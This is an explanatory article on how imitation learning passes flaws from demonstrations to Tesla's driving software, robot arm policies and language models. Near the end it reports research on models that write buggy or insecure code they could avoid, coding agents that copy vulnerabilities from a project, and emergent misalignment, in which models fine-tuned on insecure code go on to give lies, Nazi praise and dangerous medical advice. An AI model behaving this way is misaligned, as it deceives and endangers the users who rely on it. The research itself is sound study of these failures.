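Reweighting can also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. A network trained with squared error to predict speed learns to output the weighted average of the recorded speeds. If the rolling drivers cross the line at 5 mph and full stops carry half the total weight, the car crosses it at 2.5 mph, which is still a violation.

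The larger limitation is that w is tied to one label, "full stop", which somebody had to think of checking. The same recordings may contain drivers who edge into crossings or speed up at yellow lights. Unless a labeller marks those actions, the network learns them at whatever rate they occur. Asking people to pick out good driving doesn't solve this, because they judge driving by the standards of the drivers they know. A passenger may well give five stars to someone who rolls through an empty junction.

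Labellers may also be told to let violations through. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers. Some said Tesla had told them the system should ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red. One former worker understood the aim as making the car drive like a human rather than a rule-following robot. These are second-hand allegations, but if they are true, the selection of data helped preserve violations that it could have removed.

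Tesla's measure of progress could also miss rolling stops. Isaacson reports that Musk made miles between human interventions the team's main score. A supervising driver who habitually rolls through stop signs has no reason to take over when the car does the same, so the score can rise even if the car keeps breaking the law. On a test drive in April 2023, one of Musk's few interventions was to press the accelerator when the car yielded too readily at a four-way stop.

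Inferring the drivers' goal would not remove the habit either. Under the noisily rational model, drivers who roll 199 times as often as they stop value rolling more than stopping, by ln 199 / β, or about 5.3 when β = 1. That inference is probably correct. Rolling saves time, so a car that rolls serves the drivers' purpose quite well. But it fails to serve the purpose of the people who put up the sign, who don't appear in the recordings.

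### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, covering about 2.88 million Teslas. In the opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency counted 58 incident reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most of the reports concerned two kinds of behaviour. In the first, a car drove into a junction against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about red lights, as well as six reports of crashes, four of which injured someone. Some of these cars had come to a complete stop before setting off again. In the second, a car entered an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. There were also reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight.

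In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 of the crash reports that manufacturers must file when a driver-assistance system is in use. According to *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (Jain, 2026), it later gave Tesla five more weeks to review more than 8,000 potential violations, which had not been confirmed. The evaluation was still running in March 2026. That month the electric-vehicle news site Electrek described it as separate from an FSD investigation into crashes in poor visibility, which NHTSA had just upgraded to an engineering analysis.

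The newest complaint concerns cars without a supervising driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency's summary, lists an estimated fleet of 1,000 vehicles, four incidents, and no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline at about 21 January 2027. Granting the petition would start a formal defect investigation.

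NHTSA does not attribute the behaviour to imitation in either opening document, and the red-light cases fit that explanation rather badly. A cloned policy should mostly copy violations that are common in its data, and few people stop at a red light and then drive through it, or turn into oncoming traffic. Copying could still contribute indirectly, for instance if the network learned to set off when neighbouring cars do, but nothing in NHTSA's documents shows this.

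Faulty perception is a more obvious possible cause. Some complainants said the car failed to detect or display the correct state of the signal. Bad or conflicting map data is another possible cause, and NHTSA asked Tesla whether the system's perception conflicted with the map in each crash. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. A fault tied to one place suggests an unusual layout, a confusing signal or a map error more than a general habit. The network may also have detected the signal correctly but planned badly because no demonstration resembled the situation.

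Speeding in school zones looks more like a human habit, but it too could have other causes. The system may miss the sign or fail to recognize that a limit applies only at certain hours. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to an earlier article on a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. Lambert's *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (2026) reports that the same group found FSD speeding in 55% of the 30 km/h zones it tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. At the time, European drivers could set the system to exceed the limit by up to 50%, which allows 45 km/h in such a zone. The 44 km/h average could therefore come from that setting, misread signs or a learned habit.

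Individual crashes are no easier to interpret. In July 2025, a Tesla in New Jersey failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car, killing its 82-year-old driver. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. It is not publicly known whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, or why the car didn't stop. Missing a sign altogether is also a different failure from slowing down and rolling past it.

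To show that imitation caused a violation, investigators would need to know how often the demonstrators committed it in the same circumstances, and whether retraining without those examples removes it. Only Tesla has the data to find out. NHTSA has instead asked the company mainly about what the system detected, what it planned and whether the driver had enough warning to intervene. That makes sense for a safety regulator, since a red-light crash is equally bad whatever the network learned from.

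### A request to keep up with traffic

Tesla presents imitation as a strength. The exemption request concerns UN Regulation 171, which governs systems that assist a driver with steering and speed. In the request, Tesla describes FSD as a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and says that it learns to obey traffic rules this way. Tesla argues that regulations written for deterministic, rule-based systems don't fit such a network.

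Tesla asks for five exemptions. Four concern things like when the car may start a manoeuvre by itself and how hard it may corner. The fifth would let FSD drive at a speed suited to the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Tesla says this is because the detected limit is sometimes wrong, and a car that obeys it may then be much slower than everything around it.

To support the fifth request, Tesla drew 708 random samples from its European test cars in which FSD was already exceeding the detected limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla then removed slow traffic, which left 680 samples. FSD was at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles in 98% of these. It was faster than the median in the other 12, but was not the fastest vehicle in any of them.

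This shows that FSD rarely drives faster than the surrounding traffic when it speeds near other vehicles. It doesn't show what FSD does on an empty road, or how often it speeds, since every sample had to involve speeding. When the only other vehicle is one that FSD is following, the two speeds will usually match anyway. Most importantly, the study doesn't separate cases in which the detected limit was wrong from those in which it was right and everybody was breaking it. Exceeding the detected limit corrects an error only when that limit is wrong.

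The collision figures cover far more driving, nearly 2 billion miles by FSD on Tesla's current hardware in North America in 2025. Tesla compared FSD with people driving Teslas that had automatic emergency braking and similar features. Depending on the type of road, FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile and 48–59% fewer minor ones.

Tesla concedes that these are observational associations, not causal estimates. It divided the data by type of road, but could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and may prefer to drive themselves in snow or through roadworks. They can also take over in time to prevent a crash, which Tesla names as one reason for FSD's low collision rates. The data therefore compare a supervised system with a person driving alone. That is relevant to approving a supervised system,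 but is much weaker evidence of how well the network drives on its own.

The advantage also shrinks against European drivers, who have fewer minor collisions in their Teslas than North Americans do.

| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Main road | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| Urban through road | 1.03 | 2.14 | 1.18 |
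| Local street | 1.45 | 2.78 | 1.90 |

The numbers are minor collisions per million miles, and both manual columns are for cars with active safety features. North American FSD had a collision rate 13–29% lower than the European drivers did, though the two continents have different roads.

In Europe, Tesla's test drivers covered about a million miles with FSD and had no collisions due to its performance. At the European manual rates in the table, the same mix of roads would produce only about 0.8 minor collisions, so even ordinary drivers would have a 45% chance of driving that distance without one.

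Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, with more than 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and other road features. An encounter counted as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. FSD passed 99.2% of intersections and 99.5% of school zones, but only 92.9% of stop signs, failing 191 of 2,707. Only one of the 24 kinds of encounter, keeping out of bus lanes, had a lower pass rate. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. The results don't separate rolling stops from missed signs, so they don't show whether FSD still rolls through stop signs, but stop signs were still a weak point two years after the version 12 demonstration.

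The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and nine other EU countries had followed by November. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council asked the EU to reject two of FSD's speed functions. One let drivers choose how far to exceed the speed limit. Like the rolling stop of 2020, this function was designed, not learned by the network.

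In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Germany had said it would support the system only with this limit and a new name, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 member states, and the vote may take place on 15 December, according to the Council's *Q&A* (2026).

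### Should a car drive the way people do?

One argument for human-like driving is that other road users can predict it. Drivers behind a car at an empty junction may expect it to roll through, and a car that obeys a low limit on a fast road forces the drivers behind it to brake or overtake. Following a rule can also sometimes defeat its purpose. Isaacson describes a demonstration in which the imitating network steered around bins and fallen traffic cones, crossing lane lines where it had to. A person would do the same, and a car that stayed in its lane would be stuck.

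Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, defended the programmed rolling stop on similar grounds. In the discussion below the post, Templeton argued that rolling through a deserted junction is safe, and that many countries with better safety records than the United States mostly use give-way signs and roundabouts, which don't require a stop when the road is clear. Templeton also said that a car at the function's top speed of 5.6 mph can stop in 1.1 feet. That is about right for hard braking on dry tarmac, but it leaves out reaction time, and a half-second delay at that speed adds another 4 feet.

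The comparison with other countries is a good argument for replacing some stop signs with give-way signs, but a weaker one for ignoring stop signs. People at a junction with a give-way sign know that cars may not stop, whereas a pedestrian who sees a stop sign may rely on the car stopping. The case for the 2020 function also depended on its explicit conditions, such as good visibility, which engineers could inspect and tighten. A cloned network has no explicit conditions. It learns when to roll from the recordings, and the car's video may not show why a driver judged a junction safe, such as what they saw when they glanced down a side street.

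Predictability doesn't reduce the physical danger of speed. A car travelling at 44 km/h has more than twice the energy of one at 30 km/h and needs more than twice the distance to brake. Matching the speed of other cars does little to protect pedestrians from this. If many cars copy the traffic around them, they may even entrench the habit of speeding, because they are also part of the traffic that other cars match.

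A reader's comment on Templeton's post quotes the safety analyst Philip Koopman, who objected that the rolling stop took the decision to break the law away from the driver while leaving the driver liable for hitting a child or a cyclist. Templeton agreed that many users hadn't known the car could roll, but thought that FSD did far more dangerous things, though not deliberately. Koopman's objection applies more strongly to a learned habit, which nobody has to enable and which may not appear in any manual. The changes that RDW approved in November partly address this objection for speed. According to 凤凰网, the speed offset now returns to zero every time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default.

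## Robot arms that repeat the trained motion

Robot arms are easier to study than Tesla's cars because developers release many of the trained models and test them on shared simulated tasks. Other researchers can move one object and see where the arm goes. These are vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained largely on demonstrations.

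### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A VLA receives camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and usually the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper. Its vision-language model, which has already learned to connect words with images, converts these inputs into internal features. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of turning the features into motor commands. In some VLAs the same network also predicts the actions, while in others a second network, the action expert, uses the features to produce a chunk, or short sequence of actions. The model π0.5, for example, can produce ten actions at a time. The robot carries out the first five, then the model takes in new images and produces another ten.

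Many action experts start from random numbers and turn them into a movement in small steps. During training, software mixes a recorded chunk A with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, write the penalty for one example as

> ‖v − (A − ε)‖², where v is the network's prediction.

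After training, the network predicts v, moves the random numbers slightly in that direction and repeats this until they form a chunk like those in the demonstrations. The penalty still measures distance from the recorded motion, as in ordinary behaviour cloning, so these models can suffer from the same causal confusion.

### Why a familiar test cannot detect replay

Developers usually compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that its tests repeat the training tasks, with the same objects, instructions, surroundings and goals, and with starting positions that a person can hardly tell apart. One policy might find the bowl by sight, a second might go to where the bowl always is in this scene, and a third might have memorised a movement for the word "bowl". All three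 would reach for the same place and get the same score.

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, had already tried to test whether a learner carries over the demonstrator's intent. In their two-dimensional world, a robot pushes coloured blocks around. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement, and most of the tests change one aspect of it, such as the blocks' colours, shapes or number. A learner that has seen the robot push a red square across the workspace should also be able to push a yellow circle. The mildest test shifts the robot and the blocks by at most 5% of the possible range, so failing it suggests that the learner memorised a sequence of actions.

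The researchers chose demonstrations that would let a person infer the goal well enough to solve the tests. Behaviour cloning and the other methods they tried depended heavily on the demonstrated arrangement. Common remedies, such as randomly rotating and recolouring the training images, sometimes helped when the arrangement changed slightly, but not when the new arrangement required substantially different movements.

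### What LIBERO-PRO changed

Zhou and colleagues did something similar for VLAs. They changed the appearance or size of objects, moved objects, reworded instructions and replaced the surroundings. They also asked for different tasks that used only objects and actions from training. The table shows three models' success rates on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The group has ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

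| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Appearance of objects | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Position of objects | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Wording of the instruction | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Surroundings | 98% | 39% | 46% |

The fall to zero that Zhou and colleagues emphasise therefore applies to moved objects and different tasks. Even there, π0.5 is a partial exception, as its 38% success rate comes from four tasks on which it succeeded 88–98% of the time and six on which it always failed. The effect of new surroundings depends on the tasks as well as the model. OpenVLA's success rate hardly changed here, but it fell from 99% to zero in another group of tasks, where the robot puts groceries in a basket.

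The high scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that the model uses the instruction, because a model that ignored it altogether would also pass the test. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction about salad dressing with "xxx", the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket.

They also report that models still try to grasp when the target object is gone. In their example, the instruction is to pick up salad dressing, but alphabet soup is in its place. The arm makes the same movement and tries to pick up the soup. They show nearly identical movements when the target is missing altogether. These are illustrations, and Zhou and colleagues don't give a rate. The appearance scores in the table don't measure this either, because the requested object was still there in those tests. It is also hard to say what the arm should have done, since there was no salad dressing to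 pick up.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, provide a better check. They used LIBERO-PRO scenes in which the requested object has swapped places with another, so the right action is still possible, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be and the wrong object now stood. In 500 attempts per model on the grocery tasks, π0.5 first closed the gripper on the requested object 22% of the time, and the others each did so less than 1% of the time. These results confirm the report of grasping the wrong object and show that most of these models normally do so.

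In a separate test with three movable objects, π0-FAST, a variant of π0, reached 80% of targets that the researchers had moved less than 20 cm, but only 3% of those moved more than 30 cm. This suggests that the arm heads for a familiar place and then uses its cameras to adjust at close range, so "replay" is a slightly too strong word for what it does.

### A camera angle that replaces the instruction

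Gerigk and colleagues trained models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. The angle therefore identified the task as reliably as the instruction did, a case of causal confusion like the dashboard brake light. They then gave the models the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. With the largest difference in angle, π0 never completed the requested task, and in 99% of attempts it went for the bowl that matched the camera angle.

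Their repair, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the image features alone. At the same time, training changes the image features so that the classifier fails, which makes the instruction the more dependable guide to the task. The table shows percentages before and after the repair, averaged over three training runs per model.

| Model | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the camera angle, crossed pairs | Success, original pairs |
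|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The average for π0.5 obscures a failed run, in which the model still followed the camera about 90% of the time. SmolVLA never followed the camera, even before the repair and with the same training data, so the behavior depends on the model as well as the demonstrations.

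Task scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup to its left or right. In training, the instruction "left" always came with a purple cup and a blue towel, and "right" with a green cup and no towel. When the cues were paired with the opposite instruction, one version of SmolVLA followed the cues in every trial before scrubbing and the instruction in every trial after it. This result comes from a single training run.

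Each test involved only two tasks. The researchers set the strength of the repair separately for each model, partly by checking which value worked best on crossed pairs. A developer who doesn't know which cue a model has picked up can't make that check, and Gerigk and colleagues say there is still no reliable way to choose the strength without it.

Other repairs try to control which visual information affects the robot's actions. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model's attention to match maps of the relevant parts of each image, much as the gaze method for driving does. On a simulated coffee-making task, a few irrelevant objects on the table cut π0.5's success rate from 90% to 58%, and the attention training raised it to 85%. Producing the maps requires a second network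 trained on images that people had marked up.

Lin and colleagues first train the action expert without images, giving it the position the arm should reach. They then let visual information in only through a narrow channel that must preserve that position. This raised the average success rate by 4–11 percentage points across four models and seven kinds of change.

### An instruction that recalls a place

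An arm that returns to an object's old place could be following the scene or the instruction. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three models, including SmolVLA, still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the new instruction by going to the location they associated with the requested object's name, which was where that object had stood in its own training scenes.

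π0.5 also contains information about the object's current location. Its attention, the mechanism by which one part of the input draws on another, links the object's name to the right part of the image even after the object moves. The instruction can influence the movement through these image features or through a direct route that bypasses them. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object, leaving out closures that the shortcut could explain. With both routes open, this happened in 29 of 200 attempts. The count fell to 0 without the image route and rose to 64 without the direct route. In the original scenes, the robot still succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, because both routes led to the same place.

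Their repair changes the movement while the model is generating it. At each step, the software computes the predicted direction v with both routes open, then again with each route blocked, and uses

> v′ = v + 5 (v − v without the image route) − (v − v without the direct route).

The formula amplifies the contribution of the image route (the first bracket) and removes that of the direct route (the second). The model needs extra computation but no retraining. On the grocery tasks with swapped objects, success rose from 17% to 41%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 97% to 95%.

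More than half of the attempts still failed with this repair. When the target was more than 30 cm from its usual place, the gripper went to the right object in 50% of attempts, twice as often as before, but the robot completed the task in only 13%. The repair also has nothing to amplify when the model can't locate the object. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, because π0.5's attention barely distinguished the sauce from other objects. In π0, blocking either route produced no correct reaches.

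A separate program can supply the missing location. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose ReGuide, which steers the gripper towards the right object when the arm seems to be heading for the wrong one, then returns control to the VLA for the grasp. They tested it by changing one element of a familiar task, such as the target object or the destination. Without ReGuide, the success rates of the newer models GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA fell from 95% and 98% on the original tasks to 13% and 21% on the changed ones. ReGuide raised success rates by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. These gains support the view that the models can often grasp correctly but move the gripper to the wrong place. However, ReGuide needs another module to identify the object and measure its position, and errors in that module can also send the arm to the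 wrong place.

### A memory that works as a clock

Some tasks require a robot to remember what it has done. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied a VLA that had to pick up and put down a cube up to five times, then press a button. The scene looks much the same after each repetition, so the model keeps a memory of 32 timestamped images, spaced evenly over the time since the start. Because the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions correctly in 89% of cases. A policy can therefore do well in training by using the memory to track elapsed time instead of counting repetitions.

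The researchers made the simulated robot stand still twice for five seconds. Nothing in the scene changed, but the number of successful runs fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early. On a second task, swinging a cube back and forth, the number fell from 44 to 10. When the researchers kept the images from the same pauses out of the robot's memory, success returned to within three runs of its original level. Speeding up the time stamps by half, without any pause, also made the robot stop early, and halving their speed made it do extra repetitions.

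Zhang and An also trained a model without time stamps, but it still succeeded in only 21 and 14 of 50 runs with pauses. The pauses also take up space in the memory. In a run with 450 steps of work and two pauses of 100 steps each, about 10 of the 32 images in memory show the robot waiting. Adding pauses to the training demonstrations did not solve the problem either, and it made the model worse at counting when there were no pauses.

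Changing what enters the memory worked better. Zhang and An replaced any stretch in which the robot and the scene returned to an earlier state with a single image. This recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. On the swinging task, when the robot made empty grasps in the air, successes rose from 13 to 43 out of 50.

The method relies on exact information from the simulator, such as the force on the arm, which a real robot would have to estimate. It can mistake a real repetition for a pause, because putting the cube back where it was also restores an earlier state. It also undid little of the damage from brief, irregular stops.

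### Fragile objects and people

These experiments mostly count failed tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead measured physical effects in simulation. It set limits on eight conditions, including contact forces (200 newtons), the movement of uninvolved objects (5 mm) and the tilt of a carried object (15°). On LIBERO, the fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tasks broke at least one limit in 18–28% of runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one limit in 38–56% of its successful runs.

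Completing a task is therefore weak evidence that a robot handles things gently. But some of these violations are minor, since pushing a neighbouring object 6 mm counts as one. Fan and colleagues used the ordinary versions of the tasks, so their figures do not measure how much harm shortcuts cause. The scenes also contained no people. The force limit comes from a standard for contact between people and robots, but the researchers present it as a stand-in, not a threshold for injury. Further training on examples of safe and unsafe runs raised π0.5's share of safe runs from 85% to 91% on one group of tasks.

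The danger from the shortcuts themselves is mostly an inference. In simulation, arms often close on whatever now stands in the target's old place, so a robot with the same shortcut would probably grab a wine glass placed there. It might also close on a hand, but this is less certain because none of the shortcut experiments included a person. Even if it did, a force limit or emergency stop could prevent an injury. Newer benchmarks are starting to include such hazards. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds fragile objects and hot cookware, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adds human hands.

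Until tests like these give good results, a developer has reason to keep force limits and emergency stops separate from the learned policy. A general vision-language model is not yet a good substitute for them. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested how well three such models recognise contact and warn of imminent collisions. The best score was 56%, on a scale where 100% means no missed cases and no false alarms.

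Pausing a robot can also trigger the clock shortcut. Zhang and An mention waiting for a safety monitor as an ordinary reason for a pause, so a robot that stops to let somebody pass might then skip the rest of its work and press the button. When the controller itself stops the arm, it can keep images from the pause out of the memory. Doing this almost completely restored performance in simulation.

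## Language models that learn from flawed examples

The vision-language models inside these robot policies had learned by imitation before developers used them to control robots. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the terms used for cars and robots, the text so far is the situation s, the next token is the action a, and the text's writers are the demonstrators. Training minimises the behaviour-cloning penalty, −log π(a | s), summed over every token. Supervised fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage, applies the same penalty to prompts paired with the answers developers want.

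This penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, predicts that such a model will follow confused or insecure code with more of the same, even if it could write something better.

To predict text well, a language model has to pick up clues about who is writing, and it then writes as that person would. Suppose a fifth of the programmers in the training data are careless and get 30% of their functions wrong, while the others get 5% wrong. Without further information, the next function has a 10% chance of having a bug. If the file already contains three buggy functions, its author is almost certainly careless, and the chance rises to 30%. After three correct functions, it falls to 7%. The training penalty is lowest for a model that writes bugs at exactly these rates.

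### Carrying on a user's bugs

The Codex researchers tested their prediction on 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. They then gave Codex a new problem, preceded by three problems with correct solutions, three with subtly wrong solutions, or no examples, and ran its answer to see whether it worked.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The invented example suggests a reason the gap grew. A weak model that can't tell buggy functions from correct ones would stay near 10% in both cases, while a strong model can tell them apart and adjusts.

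The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, meaning that it gave users something worse than they wanted even though it could do better and could tell whether they wanted buggy code. The first ability is well supported, because the same model did better after correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. Unfamiliar input might instead have confused the model, but they thought this unlikely because its training code from GitHub contained plenty of similar bugs.

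A later study, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), made the task harder by putting the flaw in the function that the model had to finish. On one set of problems, success fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%, which was worse than writing the function from scratch. A model has to notice such a flaw and work around it, so the drop reflects limited ability as well as copying.

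Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the beginning of real Java files, up to a line where programmers had once made a mistake and later fixed it. Of the bugs the models then wrote, 44% were identical to the original one, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. The models may have memorised the faulty versions during training, or some of the lines may be easy for anybody to get wrong. An identical bug doesn't show which explanation is right. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that defects in code that had been disabled by turning it into a comment raised the share of defective code from two programming assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to as much as 58%. Telling the assistants to ignore the comments reduced defects by 22% at most.

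Models have improved a lot since Codex, but they still write worse code when the code around them is flawed. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which explore a project's files, edit them and run the result. In one test, three agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished, unrelated applications. Compared with having no other applications nearby, having insecure applications nearby lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while having secure ones nearby raised it by 4.4 points.

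The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code from a place where a vulnerability had once occurred, such as a missing check that data fits into the memory set aside for it, and had an agent write the missing code. The task stayed the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project either followed the secure pattern or didn't. All five agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code in the insecure projects. The average difference was 35 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. These figures come from only 20 pairs of tasks. There was also no neutral version of the projects, so part of the difference may come from secure examples helping rather than insecure ones hurting.

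The agents identified the flaw 70% of the time when the researchers had them review their own vulnerable code. When asked instead why the code was written that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project 77% of the time. A model's account of its own reasons isn't always reliable, but here it agrees with the experiment.

This copying is hard to remove because programmers usually want new code to match the rest of a project. An instruction to follow the existing style doubled the number of points GLM 5.3 lost to insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to the score it had without neighbouring code, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. All three agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code with the warning than with the style instruction. The warning seems to make agents rely less on existing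 code in general rather than help them pick out the bad parts.

### False examples in a prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models to see where this kind of copying happens. They used classification tasks, such as deciding the topic of a text, and put up to 40 solved examples in the prompt. In one version they swapped the labels consistently, so that, for example, every sport was labelled "animal". After 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points lower with false labels than with true ones. The model chose the wrong label that the examples pointed to about twice as often as it had without them, so it wasn't just confused.

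A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers read off a provisional answer after each. In the early layers, the answers were about equally accurate with true and false examples, but in later layers their accuracy diverged sharply. When the researchers switched off everything after GPT-J's sixteenth layer, average accuracy with false examples rose from 37% to 48%, while accuracy with true examples fell only from 66% to 64%. In two other models, the improvement was 1–3 points. Much of the copying came from a few attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier in the text. Removing five of them closed 39% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples and caused almost no loss of accuracy with true examples.

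It is debatable whether the model made a mistake here. Someone who labels every sport "animal" in 40 examples may well be defining a code they want the model to use, just as a child may reasonably conclude that tapping the box is part of the game. The case for calling the imitation over-literal is stronger when the labels are random, because then there is no rule to follow. GPT-J was still 15 points less accurate with random labels than with true ones.

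### Answers with no knowledge behind them

Correct demonstrations can also teach a bad habit if the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. Suppose a person writing fine-tuning data looks up where an obscure painter was born and writes an answer naming the town. The fact was not in the model's earlier training data, so the model has no basis for that answer. Many researchers suspect that training on such examples teaches a model to make things up.

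The penalty shows how this could happen. If the model gives a 90% probability to "I don't know" and divides the remaining 10% evenly among 1,000 towns, the correct town has a probability of 0.0001 and a penalty of about 9.2. If the model instead divides the full 100% among the towns, the penalty falls to 6.9. The model has learned nothing about the painter, but training has moved it towards guessing, which carries over to every other question in a way that the fact does not. The robot in the maze had a similar problem, because its expert knew which way the robot was facing and the robot did not.

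Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, it became proportionally more likely to give false answers about things it had known before. Most of the damage therefore comes late in training, when the model fits the unfamiliar examples, so stopping earlier should limit it.

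This doesn't prove that the model learned a habit of guessing, because new facts might also interfere with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises evidence for each explanation. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its reply imitates the replies to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. This is what we would expect from imitation, and it suggests replacing those training replies with "I don't know", though developers would first have to find out what the model knows. Work from 2025 found that the words of newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which looks more like interference, and both effects may well occur.

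### From insecure code to malicious advice

The models in these cases stay close to their examples, but Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also go far beyond them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

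Two control datasets help identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students on a security course what to avoid. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control used the same code as the original insecure dataset, the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

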